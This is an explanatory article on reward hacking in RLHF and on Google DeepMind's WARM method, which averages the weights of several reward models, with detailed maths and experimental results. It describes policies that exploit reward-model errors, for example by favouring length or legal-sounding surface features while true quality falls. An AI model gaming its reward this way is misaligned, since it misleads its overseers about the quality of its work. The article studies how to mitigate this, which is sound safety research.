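# Weight-Averaged Reward Models and Policies as a Defense Against Reward Hacking

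## What is reward hacking, and what does it mean to average the weights of models?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring rather than by getting better at the task. Language models that learn from human preferences are vulnerable to it because people cannot rate every response during training, so a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, rates them instead. Training pushes the language model towards responses that score well, including those the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. After a while, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

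In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published two defences against reward hacking that average the corresponding parameters of several identically shaped networks to produce a single network. *WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages reward models. *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies) averages the language models themselves. It is not obvious that either should work, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a network that performs poorly.

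### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a pre-trained language model, which has learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the three stages they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT model.
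2. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses each. The team trained a reward model on the pairwise comparisons that those rankings contain.
3. The SFT model then wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model in training is the policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

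The second stage needs a way to get from "this one is better" to a number. The usual assumption goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻, given prompt x, depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the labeler actually made:

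loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. The formula doesn't set a zero point for the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted them until the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

In the third stage the policy π does not simply maximize the score. It maximizes the average, over its own responses, of

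r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is the SFT model and β sets the strength of a penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the SFT model would rarely write. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

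This objective has an exact solution, given by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Each response's probability under the SFT model is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The exponential magnifies the reward model's errors. With β at 0.2, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes about 150 times more likely, relative to correctly scored responses, than it should be.

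The reward models here all output a number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists generative reward models, which can write a judgement as text, and implicit ones, which use the policy's own probabilities as the reward.

### Best-of-N

A policy can also chase a reward model without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Larger N means more pressure on the reward model, and a standard formula converts N into a KL divergence:

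KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

We can derive the expression above by representing each response by its rank among everything the SFT model might write, as a number u between 0 and 1. For a single sample, u is spread evenly. For the best of N samples, u has density N·u^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that density equals the expression. This is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, for N = 16, and about 6 nats for N = 1,000.

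Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though papers had treated it as exact for some years. For example, if a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is a good approximation when each response is so unlikely that N samples rarely contain a repeat, which is roughly true of long free-form text.

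### The overoptimization curve

Stiennon and colleagues found early evidence that optimizing too much against a reward model can make a policy worse. They trained several summarization policies against one reward model, with different KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Summaries improved when policies moved a little way from the SFT model but got worse when they moved further. For the policies furthest from the SFT model, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

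Human labels cost too much to trace such a curve finely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a model. A reward model of 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth, and its score was the "gold" reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used these to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller model's score is the proxy reward, the quantity the policy tries to maximize. (Ramé and colleagues use the term control reward for the score of a separate, stronger model that serves only to check for hacking.)

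In every run the proxy reward kept rising with KL, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that two formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and R = 0 is the SFT model's level. The constant a governs the early gain and b the later damage. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Past the return to zero in either case, the SFT model would have been the better choice. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where the prediction held.

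Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked higher and fell more slowly. Training the reward model on more data also helped. The size of the policy mattered little, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty, the standard defence, let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL but did not improve the gold reward at that KL, so it worked much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, it suggests that improving the reward model helps more than strengthening the KL penalty.

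KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimization between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL for the same gain, so a KL of 10 nats does not mean the same amount of optimization under both.

Later work found the same curve in other settings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and related methods, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality also degrades at higher KL with these methods. However, the true reward does not always rise at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legalese. The proxy reward climbed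 from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Gao and colleagues could not pin down how the amount of preference data affects overoptimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Raising KL much beyond log M adds no gain and risks overoptimization. They tested how the gain depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, though plain log M did nearly as well at 99.0%. Under either fit, the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square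 root of log M by only 40%, which is a reason to look for improvements other than more labels.

### Where reward models go wrong

Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to two weaknesses in the reward model. The first is distribution shift. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, but the policy keeps changing during training, and its responses drift away from that set. Gao and colleagues give the example of a training set in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may learn to favor length without limit, and the policy will then produce answers past the point where extra length helps. A reward model can also become overconfident far from its training data and give extreme scores, which push the policy further in the same direction.

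The other weakness is inconsistent labels. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues call this rate "quite high", while Ramé and colleagues cite it as low. Careless labelers cannot be the whole explanation for the disagreement, because even the researchers who defined the task in the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Still, the noise is large, since 72.6% agreement would mean that about one label in six is wrong if every pair had one right answer and each labeler found it independently with the same probability. Tired or confused labelers may also judge by easy cues such as length, bullet points or politeness, and these errors are worse than random ones because a reward model can learn them.

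The two weaknesses probably do not contribute equally to the fall in the curve. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If signal and noise have equal variance, each point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training distribution. Their set-up supports this, since the gold reward collapsed even though the labels were fully consistent, with the gold model always marking its higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

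### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

If separate reward models make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Early RLHF work already did this with a prediction ensemble: run several reward models on the same response and average their scores. For two models with parameters φ₁ and φ₂, the score is

prediction ensemble: ½ r(x, y; φ₁) + ½ r(x, y; φ₂)

A weight average moves the averaging inside the function:

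weight average: r(x, y; ½φ₁ + ½φ₂)

The ensemble has to store and run every member to score a response. The weight average is a single network, so it needs only the memory and computation of one model, however many were averaged. The two formulas would give identical results if the score were a linear function of the parameters, but neural networks are not linear, so the results can be completely different.

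Averaging the weights of two networks can fail badly even when both compute the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden units and computes max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x). With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, it outputs the absolute value of x. With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, it does the same, because the two units have only traded places. A prediction ensemble of these two networks also outputs the absolute value of x, but their weight average has w₁ = w₂ = 0 and outputs zero for every input. Real networks have thousands of units per layer, which training can arrange in any order, so there is no reason to expect the units of two independently trained networks to line up.

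Experiments support this. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, varying only the random order and augmentation of the training data. They then tested networks at points along the straight line between the two finished sets of weights. For all but the smallest architecture, error between the endpoints rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when the two copies shared the early part of training before separating. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for one standard network, and 20% for a larger one.

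The name for this absence of a hump is linear mode connectivity. In the version that Ramé and colleagues use for reward models, two networks have the property if, for every mixing weight λ between 0 and 1,

Acc( (1−λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1−λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂)

where Acc is the share of test comparisons that the model orders correctly. Any blend of the parameters is then at least as accurate as the same blend of the two accuracies. The condition permits the blend to beat both of its parents.

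Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights share a very long period of early training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of image models from one set of pre-trained weights and found no barrier, or rise in error, on the straight line between them. Pairs that started from random weights had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models also ended up closer together. On one collection of photographs, they were 193 units apart in parameter space, compared with 815 for the pair that started from random weights. Fine-tuning moves a network so little that both copies stay in the same basin, a region of low error where the straight line between two good networks passes only through other good ones.

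Staying in the basin explains why averaging does no harm, and earlier work on weight averaging suggests why it may help. Stochastic weight averaging, introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), takes the mean of a network's parameters at many points in a single training run. According to *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), training tends to circle the region of good solutions without reaching its middle, and the mean lies closer to the middle. *Model soups* (2022) averaged models from separate fine-tuning runs and often got a better model than the best single run, with no extra computation when the model is used. WiSE-FT, from the same period, averages a fine-tuned image model with the pre-trained model it came from to recover robustness lost in fine-tuning. WARM in effect applies the model soups method to reward models, and the last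 step of WARP resembles WiSE-FT.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and there are counterexamples among language models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained BERT model. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the random start of the final layer, yet some pairs had large barriers between them. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models fell into two clusters, one that relied on overlapping words regardless of their order and one that was sensitive to syntax. The straight path between two models had a barrier if they came from different clusters, but not if they came from the same one. A reward model is also a language model with a new final layer, fine-tuned to classify text. Shared pre-training therefore makes a path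 without barriers between two reward models likely but doesn't guarantee it, so anyone who wants to average them has to test the path first.

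## How is a weight-averaged reward model built?

Ramé and colleagues trained their reward models in a way meant to avoid barriers on the path between them. Their procedure, WARM, has three steps.

1. Make M copies of the SFT model. In each copy, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a scoring layer, which outputs a weighted sum of the network's internal features as the reward. Every copy starts with the same scoring layer.
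2. Fine-tune each copy separately on the same preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss, using slightly different training settings.
3. Take the plain mean of the M sets of parameters.

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The mean then takes the place of the ordinary reward model in best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

The team built its reward models for the Reddit summarization task of Stiennon and colleagues. Variants of GPT-3 wrote the training summaries, and PaLM-L, a large Google language model, provided the preference labels instead of people. The reward models were much smaller PaLM-XXS models, each trained for 10,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step.

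### The shared scoring layer

The simplest way to start the scoring layer is to fill it with random numbers and let fine-tuning correct them, but this is risky if the models are to be averaged. As with the swapped hidden units, two models can compute the same function and still cancel out. If one multiplies the quality q of a response by a scoring weight of 1, and the other multiplies −q by −1, both output q, but their weight average outputs zero. More generally, for two models that each multiply a feature f by a scoring weight ω, and whose features average cleanly, the two kinds of average differ by

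prediction ensemble − weight average = ¼ (ω₁ − ω₂)(f₁ − f₂)

The difference disappears when the scoring layers are identical, no matter how much the features differ. This is a reason to start every copy with the same scoring layer.

WARM also trains the scoring layer in advance by linear probing, which trains only that layer and freezes the rest of the network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why this helps. Fine-tuning from a random final layer changes the features and the final layer at the same time. The features change for inputs that resemble the training data and change much less for other inputs. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so it works poorly on those other inputs. On ten image benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59% accuracy on data unlike the training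 set, against 66% for linear probing alone. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning did about 10 points better than ordinary fine-tuning and moved the features 10 to 100 times less. The smaller movement helps WARM because it keeps separately trained copies close together. The extra step takes little compute, since it trains only one layer.

WARM takes this step from DiWA, a method for averaging image classifiers that Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They found that an average could do worse than its members if their final layers started out different. Sharing a random final layer did not always solve the problem. On one benchmark of wildlife photographs, the weight average of 20 models with a shared random layer scored 48.9%, while a prediction ensemble scored 51.0%. With linear probing, the weight average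 scored 51.4% and the ensemble 50.8%. Slides on WARM by Ramé and colleagues also report that weight averaging matched or beat prediction averaging "except when no linear probing".

### Diversity and mergeability

Averaging M identical models would achieve nothing, and averaging models that are too far apart would ruin them. The DiWA paper expresses this trade-off in a formula for the expected squared error of a weight average:

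error = bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M + a term that grows with the squared distance between the models

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible runs. Variance measures how much predictions change from run to run, and covariance measures how much different runs err in the same direction. Averaging M models divides the variance by M but does not change the bias.

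The covariance limits how much averaging more models can help. If it is half the variance, averaging six models cuts the sum of the two middle terms to 58% of a single model's variance. Averaging ten cuts it to 55%, and no number of models gets it below 50%. After the first few models, making the runs less alike therefore helps more than adding runs. But runs that are less alike usually end up further apart in parameter space, which increases the last term. The formula is only a guide for reward models, because they are not trained on squared error.

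The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects both sides of the trade-off. In *Model soups*, low learning rates gave weight averages and prediction ensembles of similar, mediocre accuracy. Both did well at moderate rates, and at high rates the weight average fell behind the ensemble. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, found a similar rise and fall when they varied the amount of noise in training, which increases with the learning rate and decreases with batch size. Averaging two image classifiers trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 points of accuracy, compared with 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01, although the single models were about equally accurate. At much higher rates, merging failed. In *CABS+* (2026), which merged models fine-tuned on different tasks, the merged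 model's score rose from 79.15% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to 81.30% at 2×10⁻⁵, then fell at 5×10⁻⁵. The best rate depends on the network and the optimizer, so we can't tell from these studies whether WARM's settings were close to ideal.

### Where the differences come from

WARM's training runs differ only mildly. Each run uses the preference data in a different order, with a learning rate drawn from 10⁻⁵, 4×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ and a dropout probability drawn from 0.05 and 0.1. (Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.) Ramé and colleagues kept these ranges narrow because the DiWA results showed that extreme settings could produce an averaged model worse than the individual models.

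The team also varied the starting point, training reward models from checkpoints saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of a single SFT run. They call this variant Baklava because a diagram of the procedure is diamond-shaped, like the pastry. It requires no extra SFT training, since the run passes through those checkpoints anyway. The reward models still share their pre-training, most of their supervised fine-tuning and the same linear-probed scoring layer. If the checkpoints are too early, the reward models become much less accurate.

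Three learning rates, two dropout values and three starting points make 18 combinations, before counting data order. The team trained ten models for its main experiments.

Training models on different objectives can also make them differ. In the DiWA experiments, averages of models trained on a single objective reached at most 67.8% on one image test, while an average of models trained on three different objectives reached 68.4%. WARM uses one objective and one preference dataset throughout, though Ramé and colleagues suggest extending it by averaging reward models trained on labels from different groups of people.

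### Testing the straight line

Ramé and colleagues tested for linear mode connectivity on 92,000 pairs of out-of-distribution summaries, meaning they came from different sources than the training data. The summaries were written by several PaLM-XS policies, some only pre-trained and others also trained with supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. They are therefore closer than the GPT-3 summaries to what a reward model scores when it is used to train a policy.

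The team took two reward models at a time, moved the mixing weight λ from 0 to 1, and recorded the accuracy of the blend. It tried four kinds of pairing:

- two checkpoints of the same reward model run, at 8,000 and 10,000 steps
- two runs with the same settings but different data orders
- two runs with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 4×10⁻⁵
- two Baklava runs, from the SFT checkpoints at 8,000 and 12,000 steps

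There was no barrier between the models, and the blends' accuracy exceeded the linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies, particularly when the models were diverse enough. But the gains were small. The accuracies of single models and blends all lay between roughly 0.758 and 0.765, so the best blend beat the worst single model by at most 0.7 percentage points, or about 640 of the 92,000 pairs.

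A gain of several tenths of a point is probably more than luck for the models tested. With 92,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.14 points, and the error in the difference is probably smaller when both models are tested on the same pairs. But the comparison has only one pair of models for each kind of diversity, which is too few to rank data order, learning rate and Baklava. Accuracy on a fixed set of summaries also doesn't measure how well a reward model holds up when a policy is optimized against it and can exploit its errors, so the effect on reward hacking could be larger or smaller than one would expect from these figures.

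Averaging checkpoints from a single run would take the least compute, because one run supplies all the models, but it did less well than averaging separate runs. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to a poor trade-off between accuracy and diversity, because early checkpoints are less accurate and make the averaged model worse, while late checkpoints are too similar to add much. WARM therefore uses only the last checkpoint of each run.

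The DiWA paper made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 60 models from separate runs and 60 checkpoints from one good run. Averaging the top few worked equally well for both groups, but as M increased, averages of separate runs gradually became slightly better. Across five image benchmarks, with linear probing, the mean score was 65.6% for single models, 67.1% for weight averages within one run, and 67.6% for weight averages of 20 separate runs. Averaging within one run therefore gave most of the benefit for image classifiers.

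### Choosing which models to average

Ramé and colleagues ranked their ten reward models by accuracy on the 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs so that they could leave out runs that went badly. WARM with M = 6 averages the weights of the best six.

To check this rule, the team also added models in random order, in worst-first order, and with the best model first and the rest at random. Best-first was a reliable choice. Random and worst-first orders can add weak models early, and a worst-first average is guaranteed to match the best-first one only when all ten models are included, because every order then gives the same network. Across all orders and values of M, accuracy ranged only from about 0.752 to 0.768, so a poor choice of models lowered accuracy by at most about 1.6 percentage points.

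The ranking requires labelled comparisons from outside the training distribution, which a developer may not have. The team also measured the accuracy of the averaged models on the same pairs it had used for ranking, which makes the best-first order look slightly better than it is. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. In one best-of-N test, the second-ranked model selected better summaries than the first-ranked.

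Ramé and colleagues speculate that the greedy procedure from *Model soups* could do better than a plain mean of all the models. It starts with the most accurate model, then tries the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if it doesn't lower the averaged model's accuracy on validation data. With 72 image classifiers, the greedy average scored 81.0% on the standard ImageNet test, against 80.0% for the plain mean. On images from other distributions, the plain mean scored higher, at 51.5% against 50.8%. Because RLHF involves distribution shift, greedy selection might not help WARM unless the validation data were also out-of-distribution.

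Later work has tended to copy the number of reward models, M, from the original experiments. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, averages six reward models in its WARM baseline and cites the original recommendation. Increasing M from six to ten did not improve the best policy in the original experiments, perhaps because the last four models were the weakest.

### What it costs

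With M = 6, WARM requires six fine-tuning runs, while an ordinary reward model requires one. The runs do not need to exchange data, so a developer with enough machines can train all six in the time of one. Choosing the best six of ten models, as Ramé and colleagues did, requires ten runs, although developers who search for good training settings would do several anyway. A prediction ensemble of the same models takes just as much compute to train.

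The saving comes when the reward model is used. The strongest WARM policy trained for 3,500 steps with 128 responses per step, so the reward model had to score 448,000 responses.

| | Single reward model | Prediction ensemble, M = 6 | WARM, M = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning runs, before any selection | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward models in memory during use | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Forward passes per response | 1 | 6 | 1 |
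| Forward passes for 448,000 responses | 448,000 | about 2.7 million | 448,000 |

WARM's memory saving matters more when the reward models are large relative to everything else in memory. According to the slides by Ramé and colleagues, the reward models had 1 billion parameters and the policy had 8 billion. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also trains a value model, which predicts the reward and is as large as the policy. Together with one reward model, that makes about 17 billion parameters. Five more reward models would add about 30%, which is significant but manageable. If the reward models were as large as the policy, the five extra ones would add 40 billion parameters to a total of 24 billion. Larger reward models tend to perform better, so WARM saves the most memory when developers use the best reward models. Even with the small reward models, the team ran prediction ensembles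 only for M = 2, citing the computation required.

Adding another model to a weight average is also easy, because it doesn't require the original models. To add a seventh model to an average of six, one multiplies the average by six, adds the new model's parameters and divides by seven.

*UMM-RM* (2025) avoids separate training runs. It trains one reward model whose layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and then merges the experts into an ordinary network by a weighted average. According to the paper, merging may reduce variance only when the experts' errors are diverse enough and the experts can still be averaged, so the trade-off between diversity and mergeability remains even within one model.

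## How much reward hacking did weight-averaged reward models prevent in the original experiments?

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning, and it outperformed the best single reward model in both. In reinforcement learning, which optimizes much harder against the reward model, policies trained with WARM reached a higher peak in quality and began to get worse later, though they still got worse eventually.

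### The task and the judges

All the policies summarized Reddit posts from a dataset of about 123,000. The policies trained by reinforcement learning were PaLM-XS models, about eight times the size of the PaLM-XXS reward models. PaLM-L, which labelled the pairs of summaries used to train the reward models, had 340 billion parameters, according to slides by Ramé and colleagues.

The labelling procedure comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a language model could replace human labellers. The prompt describes what makes a good summary and asks PaLM-L to reason about the two candidates before choosing one. Language models often favour a candidate because of its position, so the procedure runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results. PaLM-L's choices matched human ones 78.0% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73% to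 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested PaLM-L only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, and these are probably easier than average, so the comparison may overstate PaLM-L's reliability.

Ramé and colleagues measured quality in two ways, neither of which involved human judges. The first is the control reward, which comes from a PaLM-XS reward model. This model ordered 80.1% of the 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for a single PaLM-XXS reward model. It is larger than the reward models under test and was pre-trained separately, so it is less likely to share their errors. The second is a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which PaLM-L picks one source's summary over another's.

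Ramé and colleagues identify hacking by a fall in control reward as training continues. Their plots show the control reward but not the proxy reward, so we can't tell from their results how wide the gap between the two became.

### Best-of-N

For best-of-N, the team sampled up to 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts from a PaLM SFT model, and up to 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts from an SFT version of T5, an older Google language model. Selecting the best of these summaries gives a KL from the SFT model of at most 1.2 nats for PaLM and 5.9 nats for T5. The team compared the summaries that different reward models selected, then repeated the experiment with reward models trained on data in which it had swapped 25% of the labels.

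WARM with M = 6 achieved the highest control reward in all four settings. WARM with M = 2 also beat both a prediction ensemble of the same two reward models and each of those models alone. The values below are approximate because they come from plots.

| SFT model | Training labels | Largest N | Range of control reward as N increased | Largest lead of WARM (M = 6) over the top-ranked single model |
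|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | clean | 8 | 4.0 to 5.8 | 0.14 |
| PaLM | 25% swapped | 8 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 0.25 |
| T5 | clean | 1,000 | 3 to 7 | 0.35 |
| T5 | 25% swapped | 1,000 | 3.0 to 6.5 | 0.6 |

Most of the improvement in control reward came from raising N in best-of-N. WARM's lead was less than a tenth of that gain with clean labels, and between an eighth and a sixth with swapped labels. The larger lead with swapped labels suggests that averaging removes some of the damage that wrong labels do to a single model.

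The win rates are consistent with these results. When WARM with M = 6 and another method chose from the same number of T5 summaries, WARM's choice won at most about 62% of comparisons with clean labels and 70% with swapped ones. WARM's choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a random summary from the SFT model, but this comparison is less informative because a random summary is easy to beat. With clean labels, every reward model won roughly three-quarters or more of these comparisons.

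With clean labels, the T5 win rates kept improving as N rose to 1,000, even for the single reward models. Because quality never collapsed, these experiments don't test whether WARM prevents a collapse. They support the narrower claim that WARM is somewhat better at picking good summaries from a fixed set.

In the main experiments, the control model only approximates PaLM-L's preferences, so a higher control reward doesn't always mean a better summary by PaLM-L's standards. Ramé and colleagues therefore ran a further best-of-N test, described in the paper's appendix, using Gao and colleagues' set-up. The control model itself labels the training pairs, which makes the control reward the true reward by definition. WARM again beat the single models and the two-member ensemble, but its largest lead over a single model was only about 0.13, compared with 0.35 when PaLM-L labelled the pairs and the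 same T5 model wrote the summaries. This may be because the control model labels consistently, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove. Ramé and colleagues also observed that these labels changed how much the reward models differed from one another, which could alter the benefit of averaging. They didn't run reinforcement learning in this set-up.

### Reinforcement learning

The team trained its policies with a modified version of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. It makes a response more likely if its reward is above a baseline predicted by a value model, and less likely if its reward is below it. In the main experiment with clean labels, the strength of the KL penalty (β) was 0.003.

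The control reward of policies trained with single reward models followed the overoptimization curve, rising to a peak and then collapsing. The policy trained with the two-member prediction ensemble also began hacking early, and its control reward stayed well below that of WARM, even WARM with M = 2. Increasing WARM's M to 6 raised the peak control reward further and delayed its fall.

The best control rewards were around 11, while choosing the best of eight PaLM summaries gave less than 6. The policies also moved much further from the SFT model, with KL values of up to about 1,000 nats.

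The collapse might come later in training with WARM only because the policy moves more slowly, since a reward model whose scores vary less gives the policy a weaker push at each step. Ramé and colleagues therefore also plotted control reward against KL. At a given KL, the policies trained with WARM generally had a higher control reward, and increasing M improved the trade-off. Slower movement can't explain this result, so it is better evidence than the later collapse that WARM is harder to hack.

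WARM with M = 10 delayed the collapse longer than M = 6 but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the four extra reward models were the least accurate of the ten. Diminishing returns may also contribute, since going from six models to ten removes little further variance even if all ten are equally good. Neither explains why the collapse came later. The extra models may have cancelled some errors that matter only when the policy is far from the SFT model, but the paper doesn't test this. Ramé and colleagues also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain some of the difference between M = 6 and M = 10.

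### The KL penalty and swapped labels

The team also trained policies with β values of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. A low β lets the policy move further from the SFT model, while a high β can keep it from learning much. The best value was lower for WARM than for a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues explain that a policy trained with WARM can move further before hacking begins, so the best WARM policies have a higher KL.

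Averaging might also lower WARM's best β for a reason unrelated to hacking, by shrinking the differences between scores. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best possible policy as doubling β, so a reward model with smaller score differences needs a lower β to produce the same policy. Scale can't explain everything, since WARM gave a better trade-off between control reward and KL across the range of β values. But a developer who switches to WARM should tune β again, because the scale of the scores may have changed.

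WARM still needs a KL penalty. When the team compared five reward models at β = 0.001, KL rose to around 2,000 nats and at least one policy's control reward fell from around 3 or 4, the score of the SFT model's summaries, to well below zero.

With 25% of the labels swapped, WARM again beat the single models and the two-member ensemble, but the policies were worse overall. The best control reward was around 7, compared with about 10 for clean labels at the same β of 0.01. Averaging therefore recovered only part of what the wrong labels cost. The swaps were also random, which probably makes them easier to average away than the systematic mistakes of tired or careless labelers. (Accuracy on the swapped training pairs themselves bears on why weight averaging might beat prediction averaging.)

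### A higher peak, a later collapse, or no collapse

The experiments support the claim that WARM "mitigates reward hacking" in the sense that the best policy is better and quality starts to fall later. They don't support the stronger claim that quality doesn't fall at all.

Both judges provide evidence of a higher peak. The control reward rose higher with WARM, and PaLM-L preferred the policy trained for 3,500 steps with WARM (M = 6) to every other policy it was compared with. The evidence for a later collapse comes from the control reward, which stayed high for longer as M increased.

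In the same results, the control reward still collapsed eventually with WARM. PaLM-L's comparisons included checkpoints of the M = 6 policy from up to 6,000 steps, and none beat the one from 3,500 steps. This is expected because WARM is still a fixed network that makes mistakes, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can find them.

A later collapse gives a developer more room for error in deciding when to stop training, but the developer still has to notice that quality is falling. Ramé and colleagues chose 3,500 steps because the control reward was highest there, and measuring that reward required a reward model more accurate than any of the averages they tested.

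A developer with such a model could also train the policy on it directly. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization, so a single PaLM-XS reward model might have done as well as an average of six PaLM-XXS ones, or better, though it would need roughly eight times as much computation as the averaged model to score each response. Ramé and colleagues did not test this alternative, so their experiments show that averaging improves small reward models, but not whether it is a better use of compute than training a larger one.

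### The win rates

Win rates against the SFT model show little about WARM because the SFT model is too weak an opponent. The policy trained with WARM M = 6 for 3,500 steps has a 99.8% win rate against it, the highest in the paper, but reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model reaches 98.5%, according to slides by Ramé and colleagues.

People would probably give lower win rates than PaLM-L did. When Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS policies on the same task, with the same labelling procedure and a similar algorithm, human raters preferred the policies' summaries to the SFT model's only 71% of the time. The two sets of policies are not equivalent, because Lee and colleagues used a larger reward model and other settings may have differed. Random errors by the raters could also explain part of the gap. If one human rating in six is wrong, a policy that is really better 98.5% of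 the time will win about 82% of human comparisons. That would leave a gap of 11 points, which may partly reflect systematic differences between PaLM-L's ratings and people's.

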